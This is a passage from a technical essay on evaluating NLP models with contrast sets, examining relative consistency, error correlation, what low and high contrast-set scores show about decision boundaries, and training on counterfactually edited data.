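Take *n* pairs, or 2*n* examples, of which a model answers *a* correctly and passes *c* pairs. The lowest possible *c* is 0 if *a* is at most *n*, and *a* − *n* otherwise. The highest is *a*/2, rounded down. To find out how common each value is, Johnson and Marasović count the ways of distributing *a* correct answers over the examples so that exactly *c* pairs are wholly right:

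m(c, a) = C(n, c) · C(n − c, a − 2c) · 2^(a − 2c).

Here C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose *c* items from *n*. The first factor counts the ways to choose the pairs that are wholly right. The second counts the ways to choose the pairs that receive one of the remaining correct answers, and the third counts the ways to choose which member of each of those pairs is right. Dividing their product by C(2n, a), the total number of ways to place the correct answers, gives the probability of *c*. Relative consistency is the probability that *c* is no higher than the model's own value.

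With two pairs and two correct answers, there are six ways to place the correct answers. Two of these put both correct answers in the same pair, so the probability of passing one pair is 1/3. The other four put one correct answer in each pair, so the probability of passing none is 2/3. A model that passes one pair has a relative consistency of 100%, while a model that passes none still gets 67% because the measure includes placements that tie with the model's result.

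For larger tests, the expected consistency is close to the square of the accuracy. Johnson and Marasović imagine two models tested on 100 pairs. The rows for one right answer and for none follow from their figures.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 65 | 75 |
| Pairs with both answers right | 45 | 55 |
| Pairs with one right | 40 | 40 |
| Pairs with both wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Possible range for consistency (%) | 30–65 | 50–75 |
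| Expected consistency (%) | 42 | 56 |
| Relative consistency (%) | 93.0 | 37.1 |

Johnson and Marasović would choose Model 2 for practical use because it is better on both ordinary measures. But they think relative consistency shows that Model 1 has a stronger tendency to answer consistently, which could matter to someone comparing training methods.

The three rows of pairs make this interpretation doubtful. Both models have 40 pairs with one right answer, but Model 2 has ten more pairs with both answers right and ten fewer with both wrong. If the correct answers in each pair are "yes" and "no", each model changed its answer in 60 pairs. Model 1 changed it in the wrong direction 15 times, and Model 2 five times. At a given accuracy, every extra pair with both answers right comes with an extra pair with both wrong, so a high relative consistency indicates that a model's errors are concentrated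 in fewer pairs, which is not the same as following the true decision boundary.

### Recalculating the 2020 results

Johnson and Marasović applied their measure to the four 2020 contrast sets they identified as consisting of pairs. In the table, accuracy is the average for pivots and edits. The expected consistency and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

| Contrast set | Pairs | Accuracy (%) | Expected consistency (%) | Actual consistency (%) | Relative consistency (%) | Error correlation (φ) |
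|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 150 | 55.3 | 30.5 | 17.3 | near 0 | −0.52 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 217 | 88.0 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 97.6 | 0.14 |
| ROPES | 974 | 40.1 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 97.8 | 0.09 |
| MC-TACO | 646 | 26.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 95.2 | 0.16 |

The parser and the ROPES model have nearly the same consistency, but their relative consistencies are at opposite ends of the scale. The parser passed far fewer pairs than its accuracy would suggest, which fits its fixed preferences, while the ROPES model passed slightly more than expected.

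An excess of only 1.5 percentage points gives a relative consistency as high as 97.8% because there are many pairs. With 974 pairs, chance moves the consistency by only about 0.8 points either way. With 97 pairs, the same excess would give a relative consistency of roughly 80%. Relative consistency therefore depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data, much like the result of a significance test.

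The ROPES excess may also come from the scoring. Accuracy on ROPES uses exact match, but consistency uses the looser F1 rule. If the model's accuracy under the F1 rule were 42% instead of 40.1%, the expected consistency would be 17.6% and the excess would disappear.

Johnson and Marasović also had to assume that a model is as accurate on the pivots as on the whole original test, which is not always exactly true. For the IMDb film reviews, which they left out, the published accuracies are 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the contrast set, and the consistency is 77.8%. By the equation for pairs, the model would then get both reviews wrong in −0.2% of pairs, which is impossible.

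The error correlation in the last column is a measure that Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, recommend. It is

φ = (R − A₀A₁) / √(A₀(1 − A₀)A₁(1 − A₁)).

φ is zero if errors on the pivot and the edit are independent, positive if the model tends to get both right or both wrong, and negative if it tends to get just one right. Unlike relative consistency, φ does not approach an extreme merely because the test has more pairs, and it uses separate accuracies for pivots and edits. By this measure, the ROPES model's errors are almost independent, while the parser's are strongly negatively correlated.

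Wang and Song tested four current language models, including DeepSeek Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 2,438 pairs of film reviews. Each pair contained an original review and a version that crowdworkers had edited to reverse its sentiment. For each model, the share of pairs with both answers right was within 0.8 percentage points of the product of its accuracies on the original and edited reviews. In one case, the share was 87.7% and the product was 87.9%. They conclude that scoring pairs adds little to the separate accuracies.

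But there was little room for a difference. When a model is right about 94% of the time on both versions, its consistency has to be between 88% and 94%, and the product of the two accuracies is near the bottom of that range. In an extreme case, from Elazar and colleagues' results on Winograd schemas, a RoBERTa model chose the right referent in 89.7% of sentences and in both sentences of 79.4% of pairs. These figures match 136 pairs, with one sentence wrong in 28 of them and both wrong in none. This is the lowest consistency possible at that accuracy, yet the model's relative consistency would still be about 21%, because so few errors would often all fall into separate pairs by chance.

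### When some passages are easier than others

The counting formula treats every arrangement of correct answers as equally likely, which assumes that all examples are equally hard. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that difficulty varies. In reading comprehension, both members of a pair usually share most of a passage, so an easy passage makes both easier to answer.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in half the pairs and a 40% chance in the other half, and its errors within each pair are independent. Its accuracy is 65%, and its expected consistency is (0.9² + 0.4²)/2, or 48.5%. The formula gives only 42%. If the model passes 48 of 100 pairs, its relative consistency is above 99%, although it has no special tendency to treat the two questions in a pair alike. In general, if the two questions in each pair are equally hard, the expected consistency is the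 square of the accuracy plus the variance between pairs in the chance of a correct answer.

Miller's results suggest that such differences can be large. On DROP, the standard error was 3.05 times as large when the calculation allowed for similar results on questions about the same passage. On RACE-H, a set of reading questions from school exams, it was 1.10 times as large. The increase was greater on DROP partly because it has about 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H has just over three. According to *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018), people's answers to questions on one passage also tend to be correlated, even after allowing for each reader's ability. *A Novel and Highly Effective Bayesian Sampling Algorithm* adds that ignoring this correlation makes measurements of ability look more precise than they are.

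The BoolQ contrast sets show the same pattern. The model got 71.1% of the 339 edited questions right and about 98 wrong. It passed about 41 of the 70 sets, so all the errors fell in the other 29, an average of more than three each. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, it would have passed only about one set in six. Evidently, some paragraphs were much easier for it than others, or it had the relevant knowledge for some topics and not for others.

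The kind of edit also matters. Johnson and Marasović scored a smaller version of UnifiedQA-v2 on CondaQA, the dataset on negation, and its accuracy was almost the same for every kind of edit.

| Versions of the passage | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Relative consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original and paraphrase | 66.33 | 58.16 | 100.00 |
| Original and scope edit | 66.84 | 42.86 | 17.10 |
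| Original and affirmative edit | 67.09 | 42.35 | 10.06 |
| All four | 67.22 | 27.04 | 99.92 |

A model that repeats its answer after a paraphrase gets both questions right or both wrong, which raises relative consistency. Repeating an answer after most scope and affirmative edits makes one answer right and the other wrong, which lowers it. The score for all four versions is high because the model's consistency on paraphrases outweighs its weakness on the other edits. Johnson and Marasović give a formula for sets of any size but generally advise using pairs, partly because a strong result on two versions can hide a weak one on the rest.

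A model may get both questions in a contrast pair right because the passage is easy, not because the model is consistent. A researcher could check this by comparing each contrast pair with two unrelated questions about the same passage. If the model gets both questions right equally often in the two cases, the ease of the passage is enough to explain why it does so more often than its overall accuracy would predict.

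Without such a comparison, a low relative consistency is stronger evidence than a high one. Differences in difficulty between passages raise relative consistency, so they can explain the ROPES result but not the parser's. Edits that are harder than their pivots lower the expected consistency, but not enough to explain the parser's result. With the parser's separate accuracies of 64.7% and 46.0%, independent errors would give a consistency of about 30%, but the actual figure is 17.3%.

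## What a low score shows

Gardner and colleagues ran their experiment in 2020. For each of the ten datasets, they fine-tuned one of the best models then available on the original training data, then scored it on the original test and on the contrast set. These are the results for reading comprehension:

| Dataset | Model | Measure | Original test | Edited examples | Contrast consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
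| DROP | MTMSN | F1 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | XLNet-QA | F1 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | Exact match | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | Accuracy | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | RoBERTa | Exact match | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

MTMSN adds components for counting and arithmetic to BERT. XLNet-QA builds on XLNet, which, like RoBERTa, is a pretrained model from 2019. On the other five datasets, scores fell by 4.6 points (PERSPECTRUM) to 18.7 points (parsing), and consistency ranged from 17.3% (parsing) to 78.8% (PERSPECTRUM).

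For DROP and Quoref, the original score seems to cover the whole test, not just the pivots. The Quoref score, for example, is the one Dasigi and colleagues had published for their best model. If the editors chose pivots that were harder than average, that choice caused part of the fall in score. Gill and colleagues found a sign of this in DROP. GPT-4o had an F1 of 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test, but only 61.7 on the original versions of a small sample of questions to which the experts later added a reasoning step. The sample had a higher proportion of questions with numerical answers, which earn no partial credit, but Gill and colleagues did not think this alone explained the difference.

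### From wrong answers to a wrong boundary

The argument from these scores to a misplaced decision boundary has four premises:

1. The gold labels of the edited examples are correct.
2. The edits stay within the task that the dataset's creators had in mind.
3. People can answer the edited examples.
4. The model gets some of them wrong.

It follows that, near those pivots, the model divides inputs between answers differently from the way the task intends.

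If the labels are correct and the model's answers don't match them, the model is wrong about those particular inputs. The other two premises are needed to show that the mistakes matter. Without them, the model might be failing at a different task or at questions that no reader could answer.

A low score shows that a model's decision boundary is in the wrong place, but not why. Gardner and colleagues also write that models have "overfit" to artifacts in the datasets. That claim needs its own evidence, because a model could also miss an edited question through weak arithmetic or a poor grasp of pronouns.

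An error on an edited example adds most when the model answered the pivot correctly. Otherwise the ordinary test had already exposed a problem with that passage. *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities* (2024) therefore describes a more lenient version of consistency, which counts only the pairs whose original question the model got right:

pairs with both answers right / pairs with the original answer right.

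For datasets with one edit per pivot (the original question), the 2020 scores allow a rough estimate of how often the model got the edited version right after answering the pivot correctly. Assuming the model was as accurate on the pivots as on the whole test, the estimate is 87% for PERSPECTRUM, 37% for ROPES and 21% for MC-TACO. But the model also got 62% of the original MC-TACO questions wrong, so about two thirds of the sets it failed included a wrong answer to the original question.

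### Are the labels right?

A few of the experts' labels are doubtful, such as the BoolQ answer about *The Fate of the Furious*. To see whether bad labels could explain the results, suppose that the edited questions were no harder than the originals and that the model lost every point on the mislabelled ones. If *m* is the share of wrong labels in DROP, then

79.9 × (1 − m) = 54.2,

which gives m = 32%. By the same reasoning, about a fifth of the labels in Quoref and BoolQ would have to be wrong, a third in ROPES and nearly two thirds in MC-TACO. Error rates this high are unlikely in sets that specialists wrote and checked.

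Some outside evidence on DROP comes from Gill and colleagues, who had 16 researchers compare human-written and model-written edits. The researchers accepted 84.4% of the experts' added-step edits and a similar share of the original questions (78.1%), so the edits do not look worse than the questions they replaced. However, the researchers judged the questions, not the gold answers.

Even for the less reliable edits that Geva and colleagues made with a program, faulty examples explained only part of the fall in scores.

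### Do the edits stay within the task?

Gardner and colleagues told editors to keep to the phenomena in the original test, but relied on the editors' judgment to enforce this. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that experts who write test examples may favour, even unintentionally, phenomena that researchers already study. They consider this useful for diagnosing particular faults but "counterproductive" in a benchmark meant to cover a whole task. They also argue that the trend towards adversarial tests outside the training distribution "only obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure".

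The criticism is aimed mainly at tests built from a model's own errors, and it applies less to contrast sets because they start from ordinary test questions. The point about experts still applies, since the DROP editors knew about the event-order pattern and looked for it. A consistency of 39% therefore does not mean that MTMSN would misread 61% of the passages a user might give it. The bias affects how widespread the errors appear to be, but a clear error on a fair question still counts.

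BoolQ is the weakest case, because its questions have no particular skill behind them.

### Can people answer the edited examples?

Gardner and colleagues tested whether the contrast sets were "simply harder or noisier than regular test sets" by answering at least 100 original examples from each of four datasets, and one edited version of each example.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's fall | Model's fall |
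|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" describes human performance on the original and contrast sets as comparable, which is generous for Quoref. There, people's shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled, from 4.8 to 11.6 points, while the model's grew by only half, from 29.5 to 44.6. Some of the Quoref edits were evidently harder or less clear than the originals. If this lowered the model's score by as many points as it lowered people's, about eight points of the model's 15-point drop remain unexplained.

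The ROPES result seems to support the argument better, but it is imprecise. If results on the two versions are independent, with 100 questions in each, the 95% margin of error on the three-point fall in people's scores is about 12 points. In that case, their true fall could be as large as the model's. The real margin is probably narrower, because questions that are hard before editing tend to be hard afterwards too.

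Members of the research team took the test, though none answered examples they had written. They knew the project's purpose, and probably what kinds of edit to expect, so they may have read more carefully than an outsider would. Their F1 of 95.2 on the original Quoref questions is close to the 93.4 that Dasigi and colleagues estimated for people, but there is no outside estimate for the edited questions.

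The team did not check human performance on the contrast sets for DROP, BoolQ or MC-TACO, which include the two largest falls. Gill and colleagues, who returned to the DROP contrast set in 2025, list a human F1 of 96.4 on the original test but no figure for human consistency. If people did equally well on the edited questions and their errors were independent, they would pass roughly nine sets in ten. That is far above MTMSN's 39%, but a human check would be needed to confirm both assumptions.

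Even a perfect human score would only partly answer the objection. It would show that the questions can be answered, but not that they are as easy for a model as the originals. An extra subtraction step makes a question barely harder for a person, but it may cause a model to fail.

### Difficulty

If difficulty of this kind explained the DROP result, the model should have done worst on the questions with added reasoning steps. Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 of the edited questions by type and scored MTMSN on each:

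| Type of edit | Questions | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Added reasoning step | 38 | 67.5 |
| Reversed meaning, such as "shortest" to "longest" | 37 | 53.2 |
| Changed order of events | 25 | 47.3 |

MTMSN did best where the editors had made the question longer and more complicated, and worst where they had only rearranged events. Swapping two dates adds no step to the reasoning, but it makes the event-order shortcut give the wrong answer, so one would expect it to hurt a model that used the shortcut.

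Because the sample is small, the difference between 67.5 and 47.3 has a 95% margin of error of about 25 points and could be due to chance. The last category also includes edits that leave the answer unchanged.

Familiarity could also explain why MTMSN did better on some edits than others. The editors modelled the added steps on common patterns in DROP's training questions, so MTMSN had trained on similar ones, but it had seen few passages that mention the later event first.

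### Unfamiliar examples

A test can require something that no model could have learned from the training data. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, argue that unless we can rule this out, a failure may come from "a data limitation that no model could overcome". They formally define a fair test for tasks made up of small operations applied one after another, as in arithmetic. A training set is fair if a simple learner would solve the whole task by memorising the result of every operation on every input in that set. It is enough for the training examples to show each operation with each input it can receive.

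Their illustration uses eight logical sentences of the form "if A then B", where A and B are true or false and an operator in front of B either reverses it or leaves it alone. Four of the eight are enough for training if they include both operators with "true" and with "false", and "if…then" with all four combinations of true and false. If the training sentences never paired the reversing operator with "false", the learner would have to guess the result.

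The event-order questions in DROP raise the same problem. If the event mentioned first had also happened first in every training passage, "choose the earlier date" and "choose the first mention" would fit the data equally well, and a model could not learn from it which rule its developers wanted. DROP's questions usually follow this pattern. Only the date rule fits the exceptions, but there may be too few of them to have much effect in training.

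Researchers still disagree about what makes such a test fair. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) discusses a test called COGS, in which a model translates sentences into logical formulas. By Geiger and colleagues' 2019 definition, it is unfair to test a model on subjects that contain a prepositional phrase if no subject in the training sentences had one. But the paper notes confusion over whether meeting the definition is necessary for fairness or only sufficient. Geiger and colleagues call it sufficient, in which case a training set that does not meet it could still be fair.

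Even if the test is unfair in this sense, the model's decision boundary is still wrong, whether or not the training data could have corrected it. But the unfairness matters for deciding what to fix, because a developer who blames the model may try a new design when the training data needed different examples. Gardner and colleagues themselves attribute the problem to gaps in the data.

A more damaging possibility is that the edited text is so unusual that the model fails for reasons unrelated to the edit. To control for this, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2020), in *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading*, used templates to generate football match reports in three versions. In one example, the question is who scored the farthest goal.

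- In the original, Naomi Daniel scores from 26 metres and Amanda Collins from 23, so the answer is Daniel.
- In the edited version, Daniel "almost" scores, so the answer is Collins.
- In the control, the sentence about Daniel is missing, so the answer is again Collins.

A model that answers the original and the control correctly can evidently cope with the style of the reports and the question. If it then fails the edited version, the likely cause is the word "almost". Schlegel and colleagues score only these cases:

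DICE = (reports with all three versions right) / (reports with original and control right).

Twelve models, including several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and T5, were fine-tuned on each of four reading-comprehension datasets and tested on 4,200 such triples. The average DICE score was 19%. The highest, 40%, came from a large model trained on the DROP questions whose answer is a single stretch of the passage. Crowdworkers got 87% of a sample of 100 edited reports right.

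The errors help show whether a model missed the edit or was confused by it. In 82% of the cases where a model failed only the edited version, it gave the original answer, as if "almost" were not there. The reports named about eleven people or other entities on average, so a model confused by strange text could have picked many other wrong answers.

Adverbs of this kind occurred in between 5% and 22% of the models' training passages, depending on the dataset. But when Schlegel and colleagues examined 647 questions with such an expression close to the answer, the expression changed the answer in only one, so training rarely required the models to use these words. A BERT model that also trained on 12,000 pairs of original and edited reports reached a DICE score of 98%, although it could partly exploit regularities in the templates. This suggests a gap in the training data rather than a limit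 of the model's design.

The experiment used artificial reports and a narrow range of edits, so it cannot replace a control on the 2020 contrast sets, but the same control would work there. If a question still has an answer without the sentence that contains the changed fact, an editor could delete that sentence and see whether the model finds that answer.

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) propose another way to tell a gap in the data from a weakness in the model. They fine-tune the model on a few examples from the difficult test and then score it on the rest. If its score recovers, the original training data probably lacked something the model could easily learn. If the score stays low, the model is more likely at fault. They tried this on a set of inference tests and on the SQuAD paragraphs with misleading added sentences. A few examples made some of the tests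 easy, while others stayed hard.

The ROPES contrast set, with 974 examples, is large enough for a trial of this kind, but BoolQ's 70 sets are too few. A recovery in the score would also need careful interpretation, because a model can learn an editor's habits as well as the missing skill from a few hundred examples.

### A fixed preference

The sentence parser's results show most clearly what causes a low score. In most pairs, the parser attached the phrase the same way in both sentences, so it got both right in only 17.3% of pairs.

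Independent errors would have given a consistency of about 30%, so harder sentences alone would not produce this pattern. The parser's preference for verbs or nouns depended on the particular words that came first, such as "demanded talks with". A single preference for verbs or for nouns could not have suited the originals, because the editor changed 75 sentences in each direction.

The same type of parser had scored 95.7% on a standard collection of newspaper text. Gardner and colleagues doubt that an ordinary test would have revealed the problem. Any given three-word sequence is rare, so a random sample seldom contains it twice with different attachments.

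Even without a human check, there is strong evidence here that the parser's decision boundary is wrong. The evidence that it learned an annotation artifact is weaker, because linguists labelled these sentences and no crowdworkers wrote them for the dataset. Some verbs take certain prepositions more often than other verbs do, and the parser may have learned this real tendency of English and applied it even where the rest of the sentence showed that it didn't hold.

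### Tying a failure to a shortcut

A model can learn an artifact in its training data, but the artifact's presence doesn't show that it did. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on SNLI, an inference dataset in which words like "sleeping" give away the label. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis labelled 70% of the test set correctly, while one that also saw the premise labelled 91% correctly. They then took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed.

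In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which no longer contradicts it. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would still answer "contradiction".

The full model got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples right. It did worst on neutral examples that had been changed to entailments, with only 42% correct. A word-based classifier given both sentences scored 16%. So the full model relied on the premise most of the time, although its training data contained many artifacts.

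Its drop from 91% to 73% is as large as several in the 2020 experiment. A drop of this size could therefore come from a model that mostly uses the whole input but sometimes follows a shortcut instead. In DROP, MTMSN's F1 of 47.3 on reordered events is also too high for a model that always goes by order of mention, at least on the edits where that rule gives the wrong answer.

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021) provide direct evidence about DROP models in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*. They damaged the questions or passages so that a careful reader would have trouble answering, and counted how often six models, including MTMSN, still gave the right answer.

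- **Shuffled questions.** With all the words of each question in random order, MTMSN's F1 fell from 78 to about 50. This shows that it made limited use of word order, though a person could also guess the meaning of many shuffled questions.
- **The first five words.** Given only an opening such as "How many years did it", MTMSN had an F1 of between 17 and 30, with the higher scores on passages that contained fewer numbers. With fewer numbers to combine, a guess is more likely to be right.
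- **Unrelated passages.** On questions that compare two things, such as whether there were more households or people, MTMSN still gave 56% of its correct answers when the passage was a random one. Another model, NAQANet, kept 98%.

The last result is weaker for MTMSN than it first appears, because such a question usually names both candidates and a random choice between them would keep 50% of the correct answers. NAQANet's 98% leaves little doubt that it ignored the passage on these questions, but MTMSN's figure suggests only a slight bias.

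A model called NeRd evidently learned which answers are common in the data, an artifact that could contribute to low contrast-set scores. Given only the first two words of a question, it found the exact answer for 17.8% of questions whose answer was among the ten most common, and for 4.2% of the others. Confirming that this artifact caused NeRd's errors on a contrast set would require examining its answers there.

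For a failure on a contrast set, the most useful evidence is a pair of edits on which the shortcut and the correct rule predict different patterns. Two edits to the passage about King Charles form such a pair:

| Edit | Correct answer | A model that goes by order of mention |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the dates | Barcelona | Castile |
| Swap the order of mention | Castile | Barcelona |

A model that errs unsystematically might fail either edit, but one that relies on order of mention will fail both in a predictable way. If its errors show this pattern over many passages, a researcher can identify the shortcut with some confidence. Retraining the model on data without the artifact could provide stronger evidence. If the errors then disappeared, while the model did as well as before on other edits, the artifact would be the likely cause.

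The first check is laborious with the published DROP contrast set because the released file does not record the type of each edit, although the editors made edits of both kinds. Gill and colleagues sorted the examples by hand and found only about 20 that changed the order of events in the passage. They could not reliably identify the edits that reversed a question's meaning.

*Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* measured five shortcuts in Quoref's development questions. Matching words between question and passage was enough to answer 28.7% of the questions, and picking a person's name at random worked for 9.4%. The most common shortcut was to look only a short distance away in the text. If a model gives the wrong name after an edit, more than one of these shortcuts may have caused the error. A list of known shortcuts is also never complete, as Feng and colleagues showed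 with cues that only appear when a model sees both parts of the input.

### Newer models

The 2020 scores are for models from 2019 and do not show the limits of later ones. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects to the habit of citing old failures as if they applied to current systems. His main example is the SQuAD test with misleading sentences. The best system in the original 2017 experiment had an F1 of 39 on the test's harder version. XLNet had reached 69 by 2019, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as a weakness of modern language models. Bowman cites contrast sets approvingly as an example of more careful evaluation, but his warning applies to their results too.

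Gill and colleagues tested two later general-purpose models on the DROP contrast set, giving them three sample questions instead of fine-tuning them on DROP. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, had an F1 of 84.3 on the pivots and a consistency of 53.5%. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 70.9 and a consistency of 35.5%, slightly lower than MTMSN's consistency.

This makes DROP's artifacts a less likely explanation for their errors than for MTMSN's, although DROP has been public since 2019 and may have been in their training data. Other causes become more plausible, such as arithmetic mistakes, ambiguous questions, wrong gold answers, or correct answers worded in a way that scores below the F1 cut-off. o3-mini failed 46.5% of the sets, and without a human score on the same sets, there is no way to tell how many of those a careful reader would have passed.

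## What a high score shows

Gardner and colleagues concede that contrast sets have "solely negative predictive power". A wrong answer to a fair question shows that a model's decision boundary is misplaced near that pivot, but right answers can't show that it is correct, because nobody can write and label every input close to a pivot. Other tests have the same limit, as Feng and colleagues showed for tests that give a model only part of the input.

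The invented passage about the Penmarrow lifeboat shows how a model can answer correctly after several edits while using a faulty rule. In the passage, the lifeboat reached the *Alma* in 1881 and the *Corvus* in 1894. Suppose a model looks for a year in each sentence that mentions a ship and compares the years as numbers.

| Version | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Which ship did the lifeboat reach first?" | *Alma* | *Alma* |
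| Swap 1881 and 1894 | *Corvus* | *Corvus* |
| Change "first" to "last" | *Corvus* | *Corvus* |
| Ask "How many ships did the lifeboat reach before 1890?" | 1 | 1 |
| Change "In 1894" to "Three years earlier" | *Corvus* | *Alma* |

If the editor stops after three edits, the model passes the set. The fourth edit removes the year from the sentence about the *Corvus*, and the model answers incorrectly because it picks the only ship still mentioned with a year.

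A model that chooses answers by order of mention would fail when an editor swaps the years, so passing that edit is good evidence that the model does not rely on that shortcut. A high score is evidence against every shortcut that the edits would have exposed, but it gives little evidence about other shortcuts.

A high score also shows less when there are few edits. If a model gets a fifth of all possible edits wrong and an editor draws three at random, the model passes all three about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The DROP contrast set has only 1.5 edits per pivot on average. A large random sample would be more informative, since a model that fails at least 1% of possible edits has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 independent ones. But experts don't draw edits at random, so this calculation does not apply to their contrast sets.

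A test's format can also overstate a model's ability. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) shows that translation models can pick the better of two given sentences and still behave differently when they write their own. This difference was especially large when people had written the given sentences. A model might likewise judge MC-TACO's candidate answers correctly, yet give an implausible length of time when answering in its own words.

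### The upper bound

Gardner and colleagues write that an expert's contrast set gives "an upper bound on a model's local alignment with the true decision boundary". The bound holds for contrast consistency but not for average accuracy.

Call a model aligned at a pivot if it answers every input within the small distance ε correctly. Such a model passes any contrast set drawn from those inputs, so

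share of pivots at which the model is aligned ≤ contrast consistency.

Adding an edit to a contrast set can never turn a failure into a pass, so larger sets give a tighter upper bound on how often a model is aligned. MTMSN's consistency on DROP was 39.0%, so it was aligned at no more than that share of the 623 pivots, if the labels were right. The bound covers only those pivots, which may not be typical of the test set.

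A model's average accuracy on the edited inputs doesn't set an upper or lower bound on its accuracy across all inputs near the pivots. Suppose 100 inputs lie close to a pivot and a model gets 90 of them right. An editor who picks five of them will measure an accuracy of 20% if four are among the model's errors, or 100% if none are. RoBERTa scored 71.1% on the edited BoolQ questions, but its accuracy over all questions near those pivots could well be higher, because the experts chose edits that matter to the task.

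Gardner and colleagues left matching contrast sets out of the training data to make the bound tighter. If a model has learned the editors' habits, its consistency is still an upper bound, but so loose that we learn little from it.

### Training on crowd-edited examples

Experiments can partly settle whether training on edited examples moves the boundary or only teaches such habits. For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of IMDb film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. This yielded 1,707 edited reviews for training and 488 for testing. For SNLI, workers changed either the premise or the hypothesis to produce each of the two other labels. Three other workers checked each edited pair, and the researchers discarded about 9% of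 the data.

The table shows accuracy on sentiment for a linear classifier that uses only word counts and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of them edited | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

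The linear classifier did no better than guessing on edited reviews when trained on the originals, and little better than guessing on the originals when trained on edited reviews. It had learned, for instance, to associate "horror" with bad reviews and "romantic" with good ones. Workers left such words in place when they reversed the sentiment, so the words no longer predict the label in the combined data. BERT's accuracy fell much less, perhaps because it had been pretrained on so much other text.

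On language inference, BERT had more trouble:

| Training pairs | Original test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300, original and edited | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on the edited data added 20 points on edited premises compared with training on the same amount of unedited data. Each hypothesis in the edited data occurs with three different premises and three different labels, so the model has to use the premise to predict the label. On edited hypotheses the gain was only 3.5 points, and a model trained on all of SNLI and no edited examples did better.

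These gains don't settle the question, since the same group of workers wrote the edits for training and for testing. To see whether the workers' style was recognisable, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited reviews from originals. BERT was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the inference pairs it scored 64.8% for edited premises and 69.7% for edited hypotheses, close to the 66.7% it would get by always answering "edited".

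Recognising that a review was edited doesn't reveal its label, because half of the edited reviews are positive. But a model could combine that cue with genre, treating "horror" as a sign of a negative review if the text looks original and a positive one if it looks edited. It would then do well on both tests while still relying on genre.

Reviews from other sources are a better check because nobody edited them. Training BERT on the combined data instead of the same number of original reviews raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on tweets and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. At least in sentiment analysis, the model seems to have learned more than the workers' habits.

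Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) offer a causal explanation in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In their simplest model, a feature x₁ determines the label, and a second feature x₂ has no effect on it but shares a common cause with x₁. A linear model gives x₂ no weight if x₁ is measured exactly. If x₁ is measured with error, the model starts to rely on x₂ because it provides more information about x₁. They suggest that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like measurement error. An editor who changes x₁ and leaves x₂ alone breaks the correlation between them.

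To test this, they replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. Replacing the words that matter to the sentiment lowered a linear classifier's accuracy by about 11% on IMDb and 29% on Yelp. Replacing all the other words lowered it by about 10% on IMDb but raised it by 1.5% on Yelp. Those other words had evidently helped only on reviews like those in the training set.

### Why edited training data can fail

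Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, got a less favourable result with the same inference pairs. They trained RoBERTa on all 8,300 original and edited pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on the 1,700 originals alone. They tested it on MultiNLI, which covers ten kinds of text, whereas SNLI has only photo captions. Training on the combined original and edited pairs gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary pairs.

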